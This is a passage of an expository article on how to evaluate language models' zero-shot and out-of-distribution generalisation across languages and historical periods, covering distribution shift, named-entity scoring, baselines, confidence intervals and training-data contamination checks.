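# Evaluating zero-shot and out-of-distribution generalisation of language models across languages and time periods

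## What "zero-shot" and "out-of-distribution" mean when language and period change

In research on language models, zero-shot generalisation means success at something for which a model had no examples. Out-of-distribution generalisation means success on data from a source that differs systematically from the training data, for example in language or historical period. A model that learned mostly from recent English web pages may have to deal with a news story in Yoruba, a Latin history or a Swiss newspaper of 1820. People who build or use the model often make a transfer claim, which states that its ability carries over to such texts. The strength of that claim depends on exactly what the model lacked, and researchers use "zero-shot" in at least three senses that differ on this point.

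### How models learn and how researchers score them

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) compares pretraining to a guessing game. The model predicts the next token of a text, billions of times over, and after each miss the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to make the correct token more likely. The text doesn't need human labels. Developers of open models take most of it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots. Outsiders do not know the details of the training data for closed commercial models.

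Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of data, often inputs paired with correct answers. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged; the user writes a request and the model continues the text. A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt contains only instructions. According to Jurafsky and Martin, worked examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format, and even examples with wrong answers can raise a score. So a better result after three Latin examples doesn't prove that the model learned any Latin from them.

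Much of the work on historical text uses named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places, organisations and the like. It involves two decisions, where a name begins and ends and what type it has. "Washington" may be a person, a city, a state or a sports team. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, recall is the share of the right answers that the model found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a newspaper page contains 10 names and a model marks 8 stretches of text, 6 of them correctly. Then:

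- precision = 6/8 = 0.75
- recall = 6/10 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the unit scored here is the whole entity. Under strict matching, a model that marks only "Marie" in "Marie Curie" makes one false positive and misses one name. Fuzzy matching accepts the overlap if the entity type is right.

### Three things a model can lack

Each of these goes by the name "zero-shot":

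- No examples of the task. The prompt gives instructions and no solved cases. In a stricter version, the developers never trained the model on the task either.
- No labelled data in the target language or period. The model has practised the task, with answers supplied, but in English or some other language.
- No text in the target language or from the target period. The model never met any in training, labelled or unlabelled.

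De Toni, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *Entities, Dates, and Languages*, used the strict version of "no task examples" when they asked T0, which had not been trained to recognise names, to find names in historical newspapers. That version is hard to guarantee because pretraining text can accidentally contain solved examples of the task. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes models' ability to translate before any fine-tuning to passages where a sentence appears next to its translation, each preceded by the name of its language.

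In studies of cross-lingual transfer, "zero-shot" usually means that the model has had no labelled data for the task in the target language. Researchers typically fine-tune a multilingual model on labelled data in a source language and then test it directly in the target language, as *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) describes. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) trained models in nine languages to classify the sentences of research abstracts, then tested one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on Polish, Dutch, Korean, Turkish and Estonian. It reached 78.0 out of 100 on Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate classes. The paper calls these five languages "unseen", meaning absent from the classification training, but as a general-purpose multilingual model, Qwen was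 probably trained on languages such as Polish and Korean in pretraining.

Scores can differ greatly depending on whether "zero-shot" means no labelled data in the language or no text in the language at all. *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping* (2026) gives results for a parser, a program that works out which word in a sentence depends on which, in 28 target languages, all of them zero-shot in the first sense. The parser builds on multilingual BERT, an older model pretrained on Wikipedia, whose pretraining data covered nine of the 28. On those nine, the parser averages 70.88 out of 100 on the more lenient of two scores and 55.92 on the stricter one. On the other nineteen, the only ones that are zero-shot in the second sense, it averages 42.01 and 27.52.

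Among the nine languages with pretraining text, the amount seems to matter less than having any at all. Breton, Tagalog and Yoruba, with at most 50 megabytes of pretraining text each, average 67.49 on the lenient score, while Belarusian, Kazakh, Tamil and Telugu, with more than 200 megabytes each, average 75.99. But these groups are tiny, and the nineteen languages absent from pretraining may also differ from the nine in other ways, such as how closely they resemble the languages that supplied the labelled data. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) has a related difficulty, because languages with little pretraining text also tend to have little fine-tuning data, so a poor score could come from either shortage.

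A test on Latin can be zero-shot for the task but far from zero-shot for the language. In *Transfer Learning for Named Entity Recognition of Classical Latin through LLM Prompting*, Chan (2026) entered the name-recognition contest of EvaLatin 2026 by prompting two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The zero-shot prompt described the task, defined eleven entity types and specified the output format, but gave no worked example. On the organisers' sample data, Claude scored 0.783 for precision, 0.828 for recall and 0.804 for F1 under strict matching. The sample held only 86 names, so one more correct match raises recall by more than a percentage point.

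Both models had almost certainly seen a good deal of Latin. Their makers do not publish the training data, but the large public web collections contain the language. For *LAMB*, McCarthy (2026) took Latin text from CC-100, C4, FineWeb2, CulturaX and Common Crawl, and combined it with other sources to build a corpus of about 24 billion tokens. Some of the supposed Latin online is worthless as training material. McCarthy had to remove "lorem ipsum" placeholder text and garbled text from bad scans, and discarded well over 70% of the samples in one supposedly Latin collection. The models' useful exposure to Latin was therefore lower than the raw collections suggest, but still far from zero. They could also have seen labelled Latin in training, including some of the 1.48 million labelled tokens that Chan gathered from earlier research. Chan's result therefore shows only that the models can tag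 Latin names without examples in the prompt.

Models that have seen no text in the test language are rarer than they seem. Even a nominally English model may have seen some, since Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found significant amounts of text in other languages in common English corpora.

### What can shift

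"Out-of-distribution" has a short formal definition. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, apply it wherever the probability distribution of the test data differs from that of the training data. For testing purposes this is too coarse, because the two can differ in several ways with different consequences. Write x for an input, such as a sentence, and y for the right answer, such as its names. The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

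p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor describes which inputs occur, and the second describes which answer is right for a given input.

In covariate shift, only p(x) changes, so the inputs look different but the task stays the same. A name tagger fine-tuned on English and tested on German has to process new words and a new word order, but it should still label a city as a place. In old print, the letter s often has a long form that resembles an f. OCR, the automatic transcription of page images, confuses the two. In one of McCarthy's samples, the Latin word "scripsit" ("wrote") comes out as "fcripfit", which changes the model's input but not the correct reading.

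Label frequencies can change as well. In the newspaper collection that De Toni and colleagues used, names make up 3.2% of the English text, 4.0% of the German and 4.2% of the French. Within the German text, the share is 2.6% for 1810–1830 and 5.7% for 1930–1950. Such a change affects scores even if the model's error rates stay the same. A model that catches 90% of the words belonging to names and wrongly marks 1% of all other words would have a word-level precision of 0.71 on the German papers of 1810–1830 and 0.84 on those of 1930–1950. This difference arises only because the older papers contain a smaller share of names, but someone who compared only the two scores might conclude that the model performs worse on older German.

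The most awkward change is in p(y | x), where the correct answer for the same input changes. Chan's example across languages is "Gloria", a person's name in English and a common noun meaning "glory" in Latin. Chan attributes the models' marking of names where there are none to this sort of carry-over between languages, but does not count how many of the errors it explains. McCarthy mentions "tablet" as an example across periods. A model asked what kind of object the word refers to should answer differently for a newspaper from 1926 and one from 2026.

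Machine learning researchers often use "label shift" to mean a change in label frequencies. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use it to mean a change in the right answer to the same input, which others call concept shift. They have no separate category for changes in label frequencies, and mathematically they do not need one, because label frequencies cannot change unless p(x) or p(y | x) does. They call a change in both p(x) and p(y | x) full shift, and include adaptation to new language pairs in it. They also describe adding an indicator of the domain to the input as a partial remedy when the same input has contradictory answers. A prompt that gives the language and date of a passage makes "Gloria" in Latin and "Gloria" in English two different inputs, each with one right answer.

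### Where the shift comes from and where it lies

Hupkes and colleagues propose a taxonomy of generalisation research with five axes, one of which is the kind of shift. The others are the motivation of a study, the type of generalisation, the source of the shift and its locus. Types of generalisation include generalisation across languages and across domains, and they discuss time periods under domains.

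The source of a shift is how the difference between the data sets arose. It may occur naturally between existing collections, experimenters may split one natural collection along a chosen property, or they may generate some or all of the data. Tests across languages and centuries mostly use natural shifts, which are realistic but give the experimenter little control. A newspaper from 1820 differs from a modern web page in spelling, subject matter and print quality, so if a model scores poorly on it, the experimenter can't tell from the score which of these differences was responsible.

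Locus means the stages of training and testing between which the data shifts. In the sentence-classification study, the shift is between fine-tuning and test data, and the researchers could guarantee it because they chose the nine training languages themselves. The parser has a second shift for the nineteen languages that are also missing from its pretraining data. When a user prompts a model without further training, as Chan did, the only possible shift is between pretraining and test data, and the experimenter usually cannot inspect the pretraining data.

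Hupkes and colleagues classify such cases as assumed shifts, where a study is presented as a test of generalisation but nobody has checked how the test data relate to the training data. In their review of 619 experiments from 449 papers, assumed shifts occurred mostly between pretraining and test, and their share had grown over the preceding years. They call this a movement "in the wrong direction" and suspect that the main cause is ever larger, often unpublished training corpora. Chan's Latin score would belong in this category if it were used as evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar language.

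### Reading a period, knowing about it, predicting what comes next

Claims about time periods mix up knowledge of language and knowledge of the world, which need separate tests. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish the two, both of which a model acquires in pretraining. A model has to read the English of 1850 to mark the names in an article from that year, but it can learn who was prime minister then from reference works in modern English. It could therefore pass an exam on Roman history without being able to follow a sentence of Tacitus, or parse the sentence without knowing who the people in it were.

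Name recognition can require knowledge as well as grammar, for example to decide whether "Washington" is a man or a place. Knowledge can also be a hindrance. McCarthy, quoting earlier work on classical languages, notes that a modern model contains knowledge of cell phones and communism, which were unknown in antiquity.

Predicting events after the training cutoff, the date after which no training text was written, also differs from reading text written after that date. No training document reports the outcome of such an event, so the model has to infer it from what came before. But a model can label every name in next year's newspaper without having predicted any of the news. Hupkes and colleagues use "temporal generalisation" for tests on text from either before or after the period of the training data, and a score on such a test means little unless one knows which ability the test required.

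### Who depends on the answer

Archives and libraries hold far more digitised text than anyone will ever label. One corpus that Common Crawl describes on its blog, CoMMA, contains 2.5 billion tokens from more than 23,000 medieval manuscripts in Latin and Old French. Name recognition makes such material easier to search and navigate, as De Toni and colleagues point out, and prompting is attractive where labelled data are missing. But without labelled data, an archive can't measure how accurate a model is on its own documents, so it has to assume that the model transfers or label a sample. If Chan's zero-shot figures held for its collection, about 217 of every 1,000 index entries would be wrong in extent or type, or would not be names at all, and about 172 of every 1,000 names in the documents would not be correctly entered. Chan sensibly advises human correctors to concentrate on the false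 positives, but a researcher looking for a particular person may never learn that the model missed the name.

Speakers of small languages are in a worse position. The world has about 7,000 languages. Jurafsky and Martin report that Gemini was trained on 140 and Qwen3 on 119, including dialects. In September 2025, the software Common Crawl uses to label the language of web pages could identify 160. Skrenta (2026) reports in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl is working to better represent languages that large web datasets often overlook. For most of the 7,000, a claim that a model handles "unseen" languages is useful only if the tested languages were also missing from pretraining. The five languages tested in the sentence-classification study included Polish and Dutch, and the score for Estonian, which had the smallest test set, came from seven abstracts.

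## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison and the baseline

"The model generalises to historical Finnish" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify a task, period or score, and small decisions about each can change the answer. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) prompted seven models to correct OCR errors in 18th-century English books and pamphlets and in Finnish newspapers from 1836 to 1918. They measured the change in the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. GPT-4o cut this rate by 58.1% in English and 11.9% in Finnish, while all six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) made the Finnish text worse. GPT-4o's improvement in Finnish depends on a scoring rule. Old Finnish texts often have a w where modern Finnish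 has a v, and GPT-4o tends to modernise the spelling. Kanerva and colleagues counted the two letters as the same. Without such allowances for old spelling, GPT-4o would have raised the Finnish error rate by 10.1%.

A testable claim has to settle such matters in advance. For name recognition, an invented example might read:

- Source: modern English news articles, on which the model already does well.
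- Target: Finnish newspapers printed between 1836 and 1918, as transcribed by a named OCR program.
- Task: marking the names of people and places, with fuzzy matching and with w and v counted as the same letter.
- Absent: worked examples in the prompt and, according to the developer, labelled Finnish names in training. Finnish text was present.
- Expected score: an F1 of at least 0.70.
- Refutation: a 95% confidence interval for F1 that lies wholly below 0.70.

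A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample. If the method is sound, about 95% of repeated samples will give ranges that contain the true value. An interval from 0.64 to 0.76 neither confirms nor refutes the claim, so the researcher needs more data.

Hupkes and colleagues provide an "evaluation card", a form on which researchers mark where an experiment falls on each of the taxonomy's five axes. The card has no field for an expected score or for a result that would refute the claim, so researchers have to add those.

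Writing down the expected score before the test matters because intuitions about difficulty can be wrong. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), a study of how language models read historical climate records, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted events from medieval sources. On one of the measures, its zero-shot F1 was higher for fragmentary German dialects (0.41) than for standardised Latin (0.32), although Latin might seem easier. The claim must also specify the prompt, because three worked examples raised the strict-match F1 from 0.19 to 0.38 in the same test. Nearly all answers followed the required coding scheme with and without the examples, so the examples must have improved more than the format of the answers.

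### Three strengths of claim

The weakest useful claim is that the model is accurate enough for some purpose. An archive that wants a searchable index can decide what share of missing names it will tolerate, label a random sample of its own pages and check whether the model misses more than that share. It doesn't need to know anything about the model's training or compare the result with performance on modern or English text.

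A stronger claim is that the model loses nothing when it moves from the source to the target. Testing this requires a second test, on source material that matches the target in everything except language or period, and a margin, because no finite test can show that two scores are exactly equal. A researcher might decide that a loss of up to 0.03 doesn't matter, and then require the whole confidence interval for the difference (target minus source) to lie above −0.03. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, since a small test can easily miss a large loss. At an accuracy of about 0.80, an interval of ±0.03 around the difference requires about 1,370 independent items in each condition, and few historical test sets are that large.

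The strongest claim is that the model has an ability in a language or period it was never exposed to. To support this claim, the researcher needs evidence about the training data and has to rule out simpler explanations for the score. For example, a program that marks every capitalised word in the middle of a sentence will find many Finnish names, though it contains nothing specific to Finnish. The model has to outperform that program before its score is much evidence of transfer.

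The claims are ordered by how much evidence they need, but a model can satisfy a later claim while failing an earlier one. A model with no exposure to Finnish that reached an F1 of 0.30, where the capital-letter rule reached 0.10, would be scientifically interesting but of no use to the archive. A model that did equally badly in English and Finnish would show no drop in performance between the two languages.

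### Two shifts at once

Historical Finnish differs from modern English in both language and period. A comparison of only these two can't separate the effects, so the researcher needs all four combinations. Suppose a model's accuracies are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Modern | Historical |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Accuracy is 0.10 lower in Finnish than in English on modern text, and 0.15 lower on historical than on modern text in English. If the two losses added up, accuracy on historical Finnish would be 0.65, but it is 0.55, a further loss of 0.10. This departure from additivity is called an interaction, and it may not mean that the shifts compound each other.

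The conclusion changes if one measures accuracy in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds are 9 for modern English, 3 for historical English, 4 for modern Finnish and about 1.22 for historical Finnish. Moving to historical text divides the odds by 3 in English and by 3.27 in Finnish, which is almost the same. On the log-odds scale, the natural logarithm of the odds, the interaction is:

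(ln 9 − ln 3) − (ln 4 − ln 1.22) ≈ 1.10 − 1.19 = −0.09

With no interaction on this scale, historical Finnish would score 0.57 instead of 0.55. Comparing error rates as ratios reverses the sign of the interaction. Old text multiplies the error rate by 2.5 in English, from 10% to 25%, but only by 2.25 in Finnish, from 20% to 45%. So, depending on the scale, one could conclude from the same four scores that the shifts compound, act almost independently, or partly offset each other.

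Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction "removable" if some transformation of the outcome makes it disappear. In one of their examples, smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The combined figure is far below the 221.3 expected if the risks multiplied, and slightly but not significantly above the 30.9 expected if they added up. A significance test can't determine which scale to use, because its result depends on the scale. In a simulation in the regression textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), two factors have purely additive effects on the logarithm of an outcome. A regression on the raw outcome finds a significant interaction, but a regression on the logarithm finds none.

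The choice of scale should therefore depend on the question. In the asbestos study, the researchers wanted to know whether exposed workers needed a special programme to stop smoking, so the relevant quantity was the absolute number of extra cancers. An archive that has to correct every error should likewise use the raw scale, because the extra 10 errors per 100 items are extra work. Someone who asks whether old spelling is intrinsically harder for the model in Finnish than in English has more reason to use log-odds, because a score that starts at 0.80 has a different amount of room to fall than one that starts at 0.90. Berrington de González and Cox put ease of interpretation above additivity. This is a reason to be careful with F1, which is not a simple proportion of right answers and so has no odds in the usual sense.

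A reversal remains under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. If historical Finnish scored 0.85, for example, old text would lower the model's score in English and raise it in Finnish on every such scale. When there is no reversal, saying that "the shifts compound" is incomplete without specifying the scale.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because each one combines the errors of four scores. With 200 independent items in each cell of the invented grid, the 95% interval for the raw interaction of 0.10 runs from about −0.01 to 0.21. The interval includes zero, so the test would not have established compounding even on the scale that favours it.

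### What else changes along with language and period

Real grids are rarely as clean as the invented one. Kanerva and colleagues were choosing a tool for two particular collections, not trying to isolate the effect of language. Their English material consists of 18th-century books and pamphlets, and their Finnish material consists of later newspapers in Fraktur, the angular "Gothic" type once common in northern Europe. The two collections differ in genre, period and typeface as well as language, and the study has no modern texts for comparison. None of the open models officially supported Finnish, which probably explains much of the gap, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much.

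The quality of the transcription can matter as much as the age of the text. *An Unsupervised method for OCR Post-Correction and Spelling Normalisation for Finnish* (2020) used the same dataset of Finnish newspaper and journal pages. The dataset includes the output of three OCR programs, which got 75.3%, 79.8% and 88.3% of the words right. A model tested on the best output has a large advantage over one tested on the worst, although the language and the years are identical. The dataset also contains a hand-corrected version of every page, so a researcher can run a model on both the OCR output and the corrected text to measure the effect of OCR errors separately from the difficulty of old Finnish.

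Annotation rules vary too. Annotators may or may not include a title such as "Dr" in a person's name, and the newspaper collection that De Toni and colleagues used has a "products" category that covers media and doctrines. A prompted model has to infer such conventions unless the prompt states them. *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Texts via Large Language Model* (2025) attributes the lead of fine-tuned systems partly to their learning a dataset's conventions from its training portion. If the modern and historical test sets follow different rules about what counts as a name, that difference accounts for part of the apparent loss over time.

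A text's fame is easier to overlook. A model's training data probably includes many copies of the *Kalevala*, the Finnish national epic, along with translations and commentary, but few or none of a provincial newspaper from 1850. Testing on the epic would make historical Finnish look easy because the model was trained on that text, an advantage it wouldn't have with the newspaper.

The modern Finnish cell of the grid also needs text of a similar genre, labelled for the same task under the same rules. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025) collects many Finnish benchmark datasets and can give a general idea of how well a model handles the modern language, but a score on a different task is not a suitable comparison. Where no suitable text exists, the researcher should report the remaining differences and attribute the loss to all of them together.

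### What a guess would score

Scores also need a baseline, the result that a much simpler method would get on the same test. OCR correction is measured by the percentage change in error rate, so the baseline of leaving the text alone is always 0%, and comparison with it shows that the open models made the Finnish text worse. For other tasks, the baseline has to be calculated separately.

The 2022 test of T0 shows the problem with omitting a baseline. Besides their main experiment on name recognition, in which T0 scored below specially trained systems, De Toni and colleagues asked the model to estimate the publication years of historical newspaper texts. The mean error was 40.5 years for English, 40.1 for German and 55.3 for French, and the medians were 30, 32 and 48. They gave no baseline, but argued that because language can change measurably within a decade, a median error of 30 years suggests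 that T0 "is good in predicting publication dates".

Their paper also gives the number of documents from each 20-year period, so we can estimate the error of guessing dates without reading the texts. If every document gets the same guess, the median date gives the smallest mean error. The median document falls in 1870–1890 in English and German and in 1890–1910 in French, so the guesses are 1880 and 1900. In English, for example, this guess is about 80 years off for the ten documents from 1790–1810 and about 60 years off for the fifteen from 1810–1830. The errors for all 69 English documents add up to 3,000 years, a mean of about 43 years.

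| Error in years | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, mean | 40.5 | 40.1 | 55.3 |
| Constant guess, mean (approximate) | 43 | 40 | 38 |
| T0, median | 30 | 32 | 48 |
| Constant guess, median (approximate) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

This recalculation is rough because it puts every document at the midpoint of its period and weights all documents equally, which may not match how De Toni and colleagues averaged their results. But it is hard to reconcile with their favourable reading. By mean error, T0 did about as well as the constant guess in German, slightly better in English and much worse in French. The small English advantage may well be noise, since there are only 69 documents.

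In English and German, T0's median error is 8 to 10 years lower than that of the constant guess, while the mean errors are similar. This suggests that T0 was often fairly close and sometimes very far off, so it probably picked up some information about dates in those languages. The constant guess has an unfair advantage over T0 because it uses the dates of the test documents. Someone who knew only that the documents came from 1790 to 1950 would guess 1870, the middle of the range, and would be wrong by about 44 years on average in English, 41 in German and 46 in French. That guess still beats T0 in French by about nine years.

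Earlier work on dating texts reported baselines. According to *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026), a system from 2011 reduced the median error from a baseline of 50 years to 23. A system trained for the task provides a stronger reference point than a baseline. *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well language models can write in the style of a past period, fine-tuned a model to date passages, and the model was off by 16.7 years on unseen texts from 1831 to 1930. The two systems were tested on different texts, so their errors can't be compared directly, but they give an idea of what is achievable.

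*Chronologic* also needed a baseline for flawless performance, because its date predictor makes mistakes even on real period text. It compares the predictor's error on a model's answer with its errors on real passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. It uses the whole distribution of errors as well as the average, because a model with no error on half its passages and twice the error of real text on the other half would match real text on average but behave quite differently. The same problem occurs with T0's German dates, where the mean equals that of the constant guess but the pattern of errors is different.

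### How uncertain the score is

Most formulas for confidence intervals assume that test items are independent, but names in historical newspapers are not. Names from one page share a scan, a topic and often a writer, so a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. Ignoring this can make the standard error, which measures how far a score would typically vary from one sample of test items to another, much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from MGSM, a mathematics test of 250 problems, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 percentage points when the 2,500 questions were treated as independent, and 1.62 when the translations of each problem were treated as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, clustering made the standard error about three times as large. Because translations of the same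 problem are not independent, translating a test set into more languages adds less information than adding the same number of independent items.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives an approximate formula for the loss of information. If each cluster has B items and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

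1 + ρ(B − 1)

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 names on 20 newspaper pages, 50 to a page, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 names carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. The 95% interval around a recall of 0.80 widens from about ±0.025 to ±0.06. Labelling the same number of names across 100 pages, 10 to a page, would reduce the design effect to 1.9 and the interval to about ±0.034.

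Since F1 is not a simple average, it has no such ready formula, and researchers usually turn to the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the test set itself. The version for clustered data works like this:

1. Draw as many documents as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the names in each drawn document.
2. Compute F1 on this new set.
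3. Repeat the first two steps at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two models, one draws the same documents for both and records the difference in F1 for each draw. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because the same items tend to be hard for different models, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference.

A variant, the hierarchical bootstrap, also redraws the items inside each chosen document. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, the simpler version's 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time, and the hierarchical version's 94.7%. Both figures include a correction that Anglin recommends for small samples, which adds an artificial cluster with one success and one failure. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary.

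The choice of cluster depends on the claim. If the claim concerns Finnish newspapers in general, the natural cluster is a whole newspaper, because a new newspaper will have its own printer and house style. Groupings can cross, as when several authors write in the same years. A cautious researcher can then run the bootstrap once by author and once by year and report the wider interval. Neither bootstrap helps much when there are very few clusters. De Toni and colleagues had only three English documents from 1930–1950, so no statistical method could turn their score into a reliable estimate for that period.

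The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on small test sets even when the items are independent, because it relies on a large-sample approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that with 100 items such intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every item right, the formula gives an interval of zero width. For small clustered tests, Miller's adjusted standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or, for independent items, the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half. For Chan's recall of 0.828 on 86 Latin names, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.89, and clustering would widen it. By Anglin's figures, estimating a recall of 0.80 to within 0.05 takes about 245 independent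 names.

Models can also give different answers to the same question, so Miller advises averaging several answers to each one. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance of the overall score by a third and four reduce it by half. More repetitions can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeated answers therefore can't replace more documents, and counting them as extra items would make the interval too narrow.

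When a test covers several languages, the choice of languages is usually the largest source of uncertainty. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (*From tests to effect sizes*, 2025) separated the sources of variation for four models on a question-answering test. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 F1 points, compared with an average of 0.7 to 1.5 points within a language from repeated answers and resampled questions combined. For name recognition, they estimate that a gap of less than 3 to 4 points on any single dataset is not significant.

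They also compared two ways of fine-tuning multilingual BERT on 61 name-recognition datasets. Training on each dataset separately beat training on all of them together by 3.6 points on average. With the datasets held fixed, this difference was about ten times its standard error. When they instead drew ten of the datasets at random in each simulation, it was only 0.7 times its standard error, partly because the sample was smaller. The advantage is reliable for these 61 datasets, but it could easily reverse on ten other languages. For a claim about languages in general, the bootstrap should therefore draw languages first and then items within each. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of how similar different models' outputs are, does this with its languages and prompts.

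Testing many languages separately also makes it likely that some differences will look significant by chance. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, calculate that if two systems are equally good on 100 independent datasets, testing each dataset at the usual 5% level gives a 99.4% chance of at least one false claim. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, N. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values (the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. It then compares the first with 0.05/N, the second with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

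Dror and colleagues compared two part-of-speech taggers in 23 languages. The p-value was below 0.05 in eleven languages, but only six differences remained significant under Holm's procedure. Russian had the next-smallest p-value, 0.0081, which was above the limit of 0.0029. Each tagger scored higher in three of the six languages, so the significant results don't favour either one.

The same applies to comparisons between models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and three after it. The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including unpublished ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests. Someone who tries four prompts in each of 23 languages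 has made 92 comparisons, even if the paper reports only the best prompt for each language.

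## Finding out what the model has already seen

Researchers can look for evidence of a model's exposure to a language, a period or a set of test items in four steps, which differ in the access they require:

| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Search the training corpus for the language, the period and the test items | The corpus |
| Estimate the effective cutoff, the date at which the model's behaviour suggests its training text ends | Token probabilities, or answers to dated questions |
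| Test whether the model remembers the test items or their answers | Token probabilities or answers |
| Look for leakage through translation | Answers to translated or altered versions of the test |

Commercial services that return only text rule out the first step and limit the others. The last three steps can reveal exposure but can't prove its absence, because a model may have seen a text and retained too little of it for a test to detect.

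### Searching an open corpus

By 2021, several researchers had reported that models thought to be trained only on English worked surprisingly well in other languages. In 2022, Blevins and Zettlemoyer offered a simpler explanation, that the training data included text in those languages. They ran an automatic language classifier over six corpora used to train the English models BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, less than 1% of its text. The web-crawled corpora had the highest shares, and even C4, which its makers had filtered to remove other languages, contained a good deal.

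These figures are rough because the classifier makes mistakes. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 lines from each corpus that the classifier had labelled non-English. In OpenWebText, 175 of the 200 contained only non-English text, but in the Stories corpus, 55 were in English and 22 contained no natural language at all.

They then tested the models in more than 50 languages, on predicting text and on part-of-speech tagging. RoBERTa tended to do better in languages that made up more of its training data, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 in absolute value, depending on the task. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orderings of the languages match exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Its performance correlated less with a language's grammatical similarity to English, at 0.26 to 0.35. For BERT, the amount of training data and similarity to English correlated about equally with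 tagging performance, and for T5 the correlation with the amount of data was only 0.13. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suspect that the cause is these two models' tokenisers, which replace many characters from non-Latin scripts with a placeholder, so the models can learn little from text in those scripts.

A correlation can't show that the stray text caused the transfer. Languages with more text on English-language websites may also share more vocabulary or subject matter with English, and the study controlled for neither. A direct test would be to retrain the models on English-only text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer call this the obvious follow-up but did not do it, and they doubt that anyone can remove every other language from a corpus of that size.

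Even a small amount of text in a language can affect a model's behaviour. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, trained a small model on Dutch alone and then on equal parts Dutch and English. They tested for structural priming, the tendency to repeat a recently encountered grammatical construction. After a Dutch sentence built like "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer", a primed model assigns a higher probability to an English sentence with the same construction than it does after the Dutch equivalent of "the chef gives the swimmer a hat". This effect grew significantly after only 983,040 tokens of English.

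The result suggests that a tiny percentage of a large corpus is not negligible, although Dutch and English are closely related and a slight grammatical preference is far from a usable command of English. Arnett and colleagues cite an earlier multilingual model that could apparently perform a reasoning task zero-shot in languages its makers had not deliberately included in the training data. Thai made up about 0.006% of that data, which still amounted to some 20 million tokens.

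Researchers can also search a corpus for particular documents. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched for documents from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. They wanted to know whether models that forecast the economy from the committee's old statements have already memorised what happened next. One of their models was OLMo-2, whose pretraining corpus is searchable. Because the committee often repeats whole sentences, they took from each document up to three 14-word passages that no earlier committee document contained, then searched the corpus for exact matches.

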